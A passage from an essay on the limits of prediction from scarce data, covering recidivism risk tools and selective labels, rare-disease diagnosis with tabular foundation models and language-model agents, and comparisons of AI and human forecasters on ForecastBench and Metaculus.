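Courts and parole boards also have to predict what people will do. The modern debate about their methods began in 1954 with the psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A later paper by Grove and Meehl, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, defines the clinical method as informal thought, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure such as an equation. The review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, a consistent but not very large advantage.

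American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared its predictions with those of 400 people recruited online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and previous offences, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did almost as well as COMPAS, which used 137 features.

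In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only a few relevant facts and learned after every prediction whether they had been right, which judges hardly ever do. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants, some of whom received no feedback.

With the original cases, they got nearly the same result. Participants were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a formula the team fitted to the same facts. But when participants predicted violent crime, for which the police later arrested only 11% of the defendants, they were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Those without feedback did worse because they greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had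 told them how rare rearrest was.

COMPAS and the fitted formula both scored 89% on violent crime, the same as predicting that nobody would reoffend. People given feedback seem to have learned mainly how common reoffending was, which is useful but doesn't help to distinguish one defendant from another.

Ranking people by risk is a better test of that ability, and here extra information made a difference. Lin and colleagues added ten facts about each person, such as employment, education and drinking, for two other groups of offenders. One group was 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom later went back to prison. The half that participants ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who went back, compared with 50% for a random half. The half that the team's formula ranked as riskiest, using the same facts, included 80%. The extra facts were informative, but people could not work out how much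 weight to give them.

A superintelligence could presumably weigh the facts at least as well as the formula did, but it is less clear that it could do much better. In the original task, untrained people, a commercial program and a fitted formula all scored between 62% and 68%. Always predicting "no" would have scored 52%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a model that other researchers had trained on more than 70,000 offenders from Pennsylvania, over ten times as many as Lin and colleagues used for their COMPAS formula. The model predicted rearrest within three years with 67% accuracy. The comparison is rough because the populations and time limits differ, but it suggests that most of the uncertainty about whether a person will be rearrested remains even when their age and criminal record are known.

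### What language models add

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about crime, so their predictions might reflect something in a defendant's file that a formula would miss. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested this on data from an experiment that had assigned defendants to different judges. The researchers asked a language model to judge the defendants' risk of reoffending from the same basic facts that a statistical model had. The language model's predictions explained nothing beyond what those facts already explained. However, this was a fairly weak test of general knowledge, because hardly any of the facts in the dataset were related to reoffending.

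*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) studied low-security correctional facilities where the usual background facts were few and predicted little. The researchers used a language model to measure features of the residents' written exchanges with one another, and these measurements strongly predicted who would reoffend.

Schoolwork also seems to be informative. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Language models predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education from these essays about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The essays had existed for decades, but a conventional formula could not use their text as input.

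A more capable reader can therefore turn some existing material into usable data. This is the most promising result for a superintelligence, which could read every letter, interview and case note in an archive. Unless it already knew which features of the writing matter, it would still need to learn them from people whose later lives are on record.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if the judge grants bail. Collecting more court records therefore adds outcomes ("labels") only for the people whom judges chose to release, and those people are not a random sample. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives its name to this difficulty, which does not affect surveys of families.

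Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but the judge can also see how each behaves in court. The judge releases the 60 who seem calm, and 12 of them reoffend. The other 40 stay in jail, but 20 of them would have reoffended if released. The true risk for people with this file is 32%, but the recorded rate is 20% because the records only cover reoffending by those released. A million more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but still too low, and a superintelligence that treated the released defendants as representative of everyone with this file would make the same mistake.

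This makes it hard even to tell whether a machine is better than a judge. The review *Man and machine* (2026) notes that researchers often compare judges' real decisions with simulated releases. Lundberg and colleagues cite one such estimate, by Kleinberg and colleagues, that a machine-learning model could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by 40% without increasing crime. Researchers can easily check a stricter policy, which would release only some of the people the judges released, because the records show what those people did. But if a policy would also release people the judges jailed, its results depend on outcomes that nobody has seen. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour calls this the core problem in such evaluations and reports that Ben-Michael and colleagues have developed more rigorous methods for handling it.

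Standard statistical corrections give more weight to released people who resemble the detained ones. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that these corrections often fail, even when the records include everything the judge knew. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, the data include no similar released people to weight. The researchers suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree, which is reasonable if the experts are right about those cases.

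Differences between judges can also help solve this problem. Suppose a more lenient judge receives a similar group of 100 defendants and releases 90, of whom 27 reoffend. If this judge releases everyone the stricter one would have released, the additional 30 people account for 15 of the reoffenders, so their risk is 50%. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* uses the nearly random assignment of bail judges to cases in New York City, and reports more accurate predictions as a result. This information comes from how the courts assign cases, and more data about each defendant would not have provided it.

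Even the outcomes courts do observe are imperfect, because most of these studies count arrests rather than crimes. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, the same behaviour will lead to more arrests there. A model given data on where people live will then predict arrests better, but may predict their behaviour less accurately. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* criticises the common assumption that adding information to a risk score can do no harm. Greater intelligence does not automatically solve this problem, because a better learner will also learn patrol patterns more accurately.

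In the example of the two judges, even the lenient judge would detain ten of the defendants. A superintelligence could estimate their risk from what it knows about similar people elsewhere, but no record could confirm the estimate. To check it, a court would have to release some defendants whom every judge considers dangerous.

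## Rare diseases and small medical datasets: knowledge brought from elsewhere

A genetic test can often confirm which disease a patient has, whereas a court may never learn what a detained defendant would have done. The difficulty with rare diseases is that each has so few patients. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of known rare diseases at more than 7,000, each affecting fewer than one person in 2,000. Patients wait over five years on average for the right diagnosis. A doctor may see a particular rare disease once in a career, or never, but also knows a lot about genes, organs and common illnesses, and most of that knowledge still applies. Medicine is therefore a good place to test how far knowledge from elsewhere can make up for missing cases.

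### Ten patients and a prior

Suppose two of the first ten patients to take a new drug have a bad reaction. A simple way to estimate the risk for the next patient is to treat the prior as a number of imaginary earlier patients:

estimate = (earlier reactions + new reactions) / (earlier patients + new patients)

A flat prior, which treats every reaction rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, has the same effect as data from two earlier patients, one of whom reacted. If two of ten new patients react, the estimate is (1 + 2) / (2 + 10), or 25%. But if the drug is chemically similar to older ones, and experience with those is worth 100 earlier patients with a reaction rate of 2%, the estimate is (2 + 2) / (100 + 10), or 3.6%.

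If the true rate is 2%, estimates using the second prior would have a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.4 percentage points over many repeats of the ten-patient trial, compared with 8.8 for the flat prior. Someone who started with the flat prior would need about 1,250 patients to do as well. This is a best case, since the second prior is centred exactly on the true rate.

If the true rate is 20%, the same prior makes the estimates less accurate. The table shows the estimates if exactly one in five new patients reacts. In the first row, each prior gives the same figure as above, because two in ten is also one in five.

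| New patients | Flat prior | Prior worth 100 patients at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.0% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 20.6% | 11.0% |
| 260 | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| 800 | 20.1% | 18.0% |

It takes 100 patients to move the second estimate halfway from 2% to the truth, and 800 to bring it within two percentage points of it. If the drug treats a disease that ten people a year develop, finding 800 patients would take 80 years. A prior worth 1,000 patients would take ten times as long to correct.

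### A network trained on invented tables

In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) built a prior from artificial data. Their model, TabPFN (Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network), predicts one column of a table from the others. For example, it might use patients' ages and test results to predict whether they recovered.

The team first invented about 100 million datasets. For each one, a program drew a random network of causes and effects. It fed random numbers into the starting points, and each link transformed the numbers passing through it, for example with a small neural network or a set of if-then rules, and added noise. The program then picked some points in the network as columns and another as the outcome. Each run through the network produced one row. Some of the datasets also had missing entries or distorted scales,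 as real ones do.

Next, a transformer trains on the invented tables. It receives all the rows of each table but only some of the outcomes, and predicts the rest. Training adjusts its weights so that it gives the true outcomes higher probabilities. The training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards and has to happen only once.

The trained network can then take a real table it has never seen, with known outcomes for some rows, and predict the others in a single pass without changing its weights. Training on the invented tables gave it a general method for predicting unknown outcomes from known ones, which it applies to the new table within seconds.

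Hollmann and colleagues explain that this approximates Bayesian prediction, with the invented tables as the prior. These tables serve the same purpose as the 100 imaginary patients, or the ideal learner's preference for short programs. TabPFN has learned only what tables tend to look like when chains of causes produce them, and nothing about medicine.

The team tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The other methods tested included linear models, ordinary neural networks and several methods that combine many decision trees, of which CatBoost was the strongest. On a scale where the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939 at sorting cases into categories, and CatBoost averaged 0.752. Four hours of tuning raised CatBoost's score to 0.822, while TabPFN needed 2.8 seconds and no tuning. This scale can make small differences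 look large, because the gap between best and worst is always 1, however close the methods' actual results are.

More usefully, TabPFN did about as well with half of the training rows as CatBoost did with all of them. That is a real but limited gain in sample efficiency, especially for a model with no knowledge of the subject. If the gain held for very small datasets, TabPFN would do about as well with ten recorded cases as CatBoost would with twenty.

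Later versions have mostly extended the method to larger tables. The first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version that handles a million rows and 6,000 columns and ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena, a standard set of tests. Several rivals work in much the same way, including the open model in *TabICLv2* (2026) and TabFM, which was trained on hundreds of millions of invented datasets according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

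Such models are a natural fit for hospitals because many medical studies are small. *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict* describes a tool that uses TabPFN to predict whether patients with acute respiratory failure will do well on non-invasive breathing support. But one comparison is titled *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*. This fits the results on reoffending, where quite different methods scored within a few points of one another. A better general prior reduces estimation error, but it can't help much if most of the error comes from facts missing from the table.

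### Diagnosing diseases that few doctors have seen

Language models bring knowledge of the subject itself, learned from textbooks, case reports and genetics papers. That knowledge may cover a disease well even if only a dozen people have ever had it.

DeepRare, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, adds reference material to a language model. It takes a doctor's notes, a list of symptoms in a standard vocabulary called the Human Phenotype Ontology, genetic test results, or any combination of these. A central language model sends parts of the problem to more than 40 specialised tools, which search the medical literature, look for similar patients and analyse genes. The model then proposes diagnoses and looks for evidence for and against each. If none holds up, it collects more evidence and tries again. It then gives a ranked list of diseases with its reasons for each.

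The Nature version of the study, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), used nine datasets from Asia, North America and Europe. From symptoms alone, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57% of cases on average, 24 percentage points more than the next best method. On 168 cases that also had genetic data, it got 69% right, compared with 56% for Exomiser, a widely used program that matches patients to a curated database of diseases.

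The results in the 2025 version give some idea of where the improvement came from. The table shows how often each system ranked the correct disease first.

| Source of cases | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The same model with extended reasoning | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads by patients and families (MyGene2) | 19% | 34% | 76% |
| Uploads by scientists (RAMEDIS) | 42% | 42% | 73% |
| Published papers (LIRICAL) | 33% | 38% | 56% |
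| Published papers (DDD) | 32% | 34% | 48% |
| Outpatient clinic in Hannover | 43% | 44% | 57% |
| Hospital in Boston | 12% | 14% | 29% |

Letting the language model reason for longer added at most five points on five of these six datasets. It added 20 points on a seventh, which had only 40 cases, all from published papers. DeepRare's lead over the reasoning model was at least 13 points on all seven. The comparison is imperfect because DeepRare can run on different language models, but it suggests that these diagnoses depended more on looking things up than on reasoning for longer about what the model had already learned.

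DeepRare was much less accurate on the Boston hospital's records than on most published cases. Zhao and colleagues point out that authors tend to write up typical, well-documented patients. A system that searches the literature might also find the very case it is trying to solve, which is less likely with hospital records.

Two of DeepRare's more impressive figures need careful reading. The 2025 version reports 100% accuracy on 1,013 diseases, but its 6,401 cases covered 2,919 diseases, so the average disease had about two patients. The other figure, 95.4%, comes from ten specialists who checked DeepRare's reasoning on 180 cases. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as a score for the accuracy of the references. It does not compare the doctors' diagnoses with the machine's, and a wrong diagnosis can come with accurate references. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease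 Diagnosis* (2026) describes the system's low need for training as an advantage, but adds that nobody has yet proved a benefit to patients.

Organised knowledge was already useful for diagnosis before language models. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) tested Exomiser and seven language models on 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases, giving them symptoms but no genetic data. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases. The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 23.6%, and the three models specialised for medicine did worse than all four general ones. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how today's would do. They do show the value of representing knowledge well. Experts had spent years describing diseases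 in one shared vocabulary, which let Exomiser compare a patient with hundreds of diseases that had only a handful of recorded cases each.

### Hard cases with simulated patients

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a system Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, weigh the likely value of each test against its cost, and argue about the diagnosis.

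In the study, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. General physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches got 36%, and those without references got 22%, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Access to reference material raised the physicians' accuracy by more than half, but MAI-DxO still outperformed physicians who had it by a wide margin. Much of that lead comes from general ability. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, relays the finding that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying language models, with the panel arrangement adding to it. The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are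 general-purpose models. However, the doctors were generalists working alone. The study did not test specialists or whole teams, who would take on cases this hard in a real hospital.

The simulation also removes some of the difficulty of medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier report on the system, describes a program called the Gatekeeper that answers questions from the case file. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the program makes up a result, and neither the AI nor the doctors can tell which results are invented. A human doctor had already examined the patient, decided which findings to include, and put them into words. Real patients forget things, describe their symptoms badly and fail to come back.

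Every published case also has a known answer, usually an interesting one, whereas a clinic sees a very different mix of patients. Suppose one in 1,000 people with a certain symptom has a rare disease, and a system flags 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Out of 100,000 people with the symptom, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the people it flags will have the disease. A test set in which everyone has a rare disease can't reveal this problem. Solved cases also leave out the patients nobody managed to diagnose, who would gain most from a better judge.

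An earlier study in Science came closer to ordinary practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on the records of actual emergency patients. The model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), a difference of about nine patients out of 76. The model was older than those behind MAI-DxO's best results, so the smaller lead may reflect a weaker model as well as a more realistic test. Doctors had already treated these patients, and nobody acted on the model's answers. Microsoft has since begun a study of MAI-DxO with real patients at the same hospital, which should show more about how it performs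 when the diagnosis isn't already in the records.

### When the new case is unlike the old ones

These systems do well because rare diseases have a lot in common with the rest of medicine. Zhao and colleagues estimate that about 80% of rare diseases are genetic, and biologists can usually explain at least partly how a faulty gene causes disease. So there is a great deal of relevant knowledge to draw on even when there are few patients. That knowledge is much less useful when a new problem doesn't resemble the ones it came from.

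TabPFN's prior covers only the kinds of table its makers thought to invent. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) gives the example of data on how people choose among options such as a bus, a train or a car. The options compete, so a cheaper train makes people less likely to pick the bus. The paper warns that a model trained on generic invented tables may give biased answers on such data, and recasts the problem to suit the model better.

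The model may give no warning when this happens. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that TabPFN's stated uncertainty is closely tied to its invented datasets. If a real table came from a process missing from those datasets, both the prediction and the stated confidence could be wrong. Similarly, FourCastNet's forecasts gave no sign that its training data had no strong hurricanes.

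Medicine often presents a milder version of the same problem. A hospital may want predictions for its own patients from a model that learned from other hospitals' patients, or for next year's patients from last year's. Prior Labs acknowledges that earlier models of this kind did worse on such tests than carefully tuned conventional ones. TabPFN-3.5 now matches the conventional models on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but conventional neural networks still lead when larger tables are included. Prior Labs made the improvement partly by changing the prior, inventing more tables in which the rows fall into groups. It could do that because tests on plentiful real data had exposed the weakness, and nobody could run such a test in a field with ten recorded cases.

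*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) found that extra training on solved cases from real patients improved language models' diagnoses of similar patients but often worsened their diagnoses of unfamiliar groups, such as rare-disease patients at a Shanghai hospital. The models had apparently memorised which symptoms went with which diseases. A system that learned through trial and error how to search for evidence and compare cases did better with the unfamiliar patients.

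Researchers describe some 260 to 280 new rare diseases every year. DeepRare can look up one published last month, which a doctor trained ten years ago might not know about, but searching can't find a match for the first patient with an undescribed disease. A superintelligence might still work out what was wrong by reasoning from a damaged gene to the protein it makes, and from there to the symptoms. That would take a causal understanding of biology well beyond matching patients to descriptions, and none of these studies tests for it.

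A judge can reduce the harm from a bad prior by allowing for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose someone assessing the new drug thinks there is a 95% chance that it behaves like the older drugs and a 5% chance that it doesn't, in which case the flat prior applies. After two reactions in ten patients, that 5% should rise to about 20%, and the estimated risk is 8%. After four reactions in twenty patients, the chance that the drug is different is 53%, and the estimated risk is 14%. Without the initial 5%, it would take more than 200 patients for the estimate to reach 14%.

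Doubt makes it easier to abandon a bad prior, but it doesn't provide a better one. If the older drugs are no guide, four reactions in twenty patients are compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 42%. A superintelligence with only those twenty results would face the same range, unless it could work out the drug's likely effects from its chemistry.

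## World events: forecasts by people and by AI

Wars, elections and coups seldom repeat under the same conditions, whereas the next twenty patients to take a drug will probably resemble the last twenty. Forecasters of world events therefore have few close precedents but plenty of loosely relevant knowledge.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of how well experts use that knowledge. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living gave him more than 80,000 forecasts. Many questions had three possible answers: more of something, less of it, or no change. Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert did little or no better than someone who gave every answer an equal chance. Experts who drew on many ideas did somewhat better than those who relied on one big theory.

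Kahneman and Klein used this study to argue that long-range political forecasting is impossible. They asked readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody could have said how. If they are right, the errors of Tetlock's experts were mostly unavoidable, and a superintelligence would have made many of them too. But their argument is about decades, and it leaves open how well anyone can forecast the next few months.

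### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's next study covered those shorter periods. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, started a four-year tournament in which research teams competed to forecast world events. A typical question was whether a certain leader would leave office by a certain date. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues entered as the Good Judgment Project. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, the project had 3,000 to 4,000 volunteers in the first two years. A radio interview with one of the forecasters then brought in 20,000 more, many of whom quit when they saw how much work it was.

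In 2012 the project put its best 2% of forecasters, the original superforecasters, into five teams of 12, according to *Superforecasters smashed all accuracy records in their first-ever competition* by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. The publisher's summary of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* describes them as 60% more accurate than regular forecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives another measure, the share of days on which a forecast was on the correct side of 50%. Chance would have produced 47%, the average was 75%, and superforecasters were on the correct side almost all the time. In all four years, superforecasters made better forecasts at 300 days than others made at 100.

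The forum post *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* credits the project's best method of combining forecasts with beating intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. That method gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the average away from 50%. The post originally credited superforecasters, as many people do, but its text changed after discussion.

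The volunteers had a long run of precise questions, with answers and scores within months, which Tetlock's earlier experts mostly lacked. These conditions are much closer to those in which people develop reliable intuitions. AI Impacts warns that the 300-day result may not apply to other kinds of question, since information about the weather goes out of date in days while information about the climate lasts for decades.

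### AI and the human limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were especially confident that it would not outperform teams of people using simple automated tools. They think that forecasts of such events have a high irreducible error and that good human forecasters are already close to it. Scott Alexander quotes the prediction in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but could find no decisive answer to them. He suggests watching whether AI stops improving once it reaches the level of the best people, which would support their view.

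The first of three relevant contests is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. A computer generates half of its questions from templates, using data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflict. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. A test for a difference in accuracy between it and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data did not show that either was more accurate. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before.

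The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, with about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, and a bot won it, Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Luck matters a lot over fifty questions. Partway through the summer, only two of the ten best people from the spring were in the top ten again, along with two of the bots. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

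FutureEval, also run by Metaculus, is the fairest of the three comparisons. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes the method. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom Metaculus selects for their record on the site, had three days for each of 99 questions. Each bot had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, and then combined the forecasts of each group, usually by taking the median. On a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bot team scores

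100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column below converts each average into a probability.

| Season | Bot team's average score | If the Pros gave the true outcome 50%, the bots gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
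| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports the latest figure, a lead for the Pros of 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring. The Pros could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots worked separately, so each Pro probably benefited from the group even before Metaculus combined their forecasts.

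Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, although AI has come much closer to testing it than it had a year and a half earlier. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval for the bot team's score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Even at the top of that range, the bots would have given the true outcome a probability of only about 51.2% where the Pros gave it 50%. But AI would have to match the Pros before it could far outperform them, so these results don't rule out a large lead later. The change between spring and summer was too small to show whether progress is slowing.

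FutureEval's questions cover petrol prices and Tesla's deliveries as well as elections and wars, so it tests the prediction about geopolitics only in part. A more direct comparison may come from *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. The group has published forecasts by experts, Metaculus users and three AI systems side by side.

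### From a question to a probability

Most of these systems use a general-purpose language model that follows a fixed research routine. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from the investment firm Bridgewater in more detail. Several language-model agents research the same question independently. Each agent chooses its next search based on what it has found so far, then gives a probability and its reasons.

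The agents' forecasts often differ, because one agent may have missed an important article or started from the wrong base rate (how often such events happen). A simple average of the forecasts works well. When the researchers had a language model read all the forecasts and choose a final one, it did substantially worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervisor agent that looks for points of disagreement and runs new searches to settle them.

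The last step corrects for excessive caution. Language models tend to say 60% when the evidence supports 85%, a habit that Alur and colleagues suspect comes from training on human feedback. In its simplest form, the correction raises the odds to a power:

new odds = (old odds)^*a*

With *a* = 2, a forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) becomes 69% (2.25 to 1), and 95% becomes 99.7%. The Good Judgment Project pushed its averaged forecasts away from 50% for a similar reason. The correction is risky when a system has misread the question. Many of the most successful bot makers also set a maximum and minimum for their forecasts.

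Developers can also train the language model itself to forecast. The model forecasts events whose outcomes are already known, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to good scores. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, gives examples. The company Mantic trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, until it forecast about as well as Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro. On questions it had not trained on, a model called Foresight-32B got a better Brier score than a general model about seven times its size (0.179 versus 0.211).

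This kind of training partly makes up for the shortage of precedents, because thousands of unrelated questions can be treated as examples of a single task. A coup, an interest-rate cut and a court ruling have different causes, but in each case the forecaster has to consider how much time is left and whether the present situation is likely to continue. Under the standard Metaculus prompt, a model has to write down both, along with one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to.

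### What made the forecasts better

In the first four seasons of FutureEval, the choice of language model mattered most. A simple bot that used one prompt and the newest model could finish in the top five, and no prompt made an older model competitive. Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and each scored higher when it reasoned for longer. GPT-5.1's average rose from 4.6 points to 11.3. The eight comparisons used the same questions, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent ones.

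The research routine later became more important. In autumn 2025, the five best bots beat simple bots using the same model by 5 to 11 points. New models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so a good routine raised scores by as much as roughly six to twelve months of model progress. By spring 2026, the best simple bot had dropped to 18th out of 173.

Search seems to be essential, at least for recent events. When Alur and colleagues removed it in a live test, their system's Brier score became 3.6 times as high. The full system scored 0.10 on live questions, which implies about 0.36 without search, worse than always forecasting 50%. Metaculus got a less clear result from 11 bots that all used an older model, DeepSeek-R1, and differed only in how they searched. The bot with no search did slightly worse than the one using a leading news service, but the difference was small enough to be chance.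 A weaker model may be unable to make much use of the news it receives.

Combining forecasts helped up to a point. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Averaging removes errors that differ from bot to bot, but weak forecasters add new ones. Correcting the bots' overcaution and other miscalibration improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in early 2025.

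None of these tests measures how much each cause contributed to the improvement from −20 to about 0, and the effects probably can't simply be added together, because a better model also makes better use of search. But the tests suggest which parts of the error fell. Search supplies new facts about each event, which can lower even the irreducible part. Averaging removes inconsistency, which Goldberg also found in clinicians. More historical cases seem to have contributed less. Training on resolved questions has helped cheaper models catch up with the leading ones, but none of the trained models in the Metaculus synthesis beat the best general models of its time.

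In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, attributes most of AI's forecasting ability to speed. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has changed his mind. He now thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do a week of his research in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. If he is right, much of what looks like good judgement in people is a substitute for analysis that a faster mind could do.

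Speed also explains some of the more spectacular reports of AI forecasting success. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A person with the same accuracy could not have searched hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, so the profit is weak evidence that the AI's individual forecasts were better than a top human forecaster's.

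### Old human forecasts and visible prices

ForecastBench's human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered one set of questions. The institute compares these scores with those of later AI systems by adjusting for the difficulty of each question set, but it says this comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects more strongly. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the participants worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teams beat individuals. An earlier company post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that about eight people forecast each question, half as many as on the company's smallest commercial projects.

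These are good objections to ForecastBench, but FutureEval avoids most of them. Its Pros make new forecasts every season and can talk to one another, yet they still finished almost level with the bots. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* had earlier made the opposite complaint, pointing out that the benchmark made people look better by comparing single models with the median of a crowd. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

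Copying is a harder problem. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and a price of 36 cents is in effect a forecast of 36%. The correlation between GPT-4.5's forecasts and these prices was 0.994, and in 26 of 122 cases it submitted the exact price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what such copying would earn on the Brier Index, ForecastBench's 0-to-100 scale:

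| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Always forecasting 50% would score 50, so the test models' forecasts contained almost no useful information about these questions until the models were given the price. Even then, they scored slightly worse than the price itself. Of the 527 entries with enough data, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and both results are significant when considered on their own (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus thinks it is fair to consider them this way because other people had already singled them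 out. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned using them.

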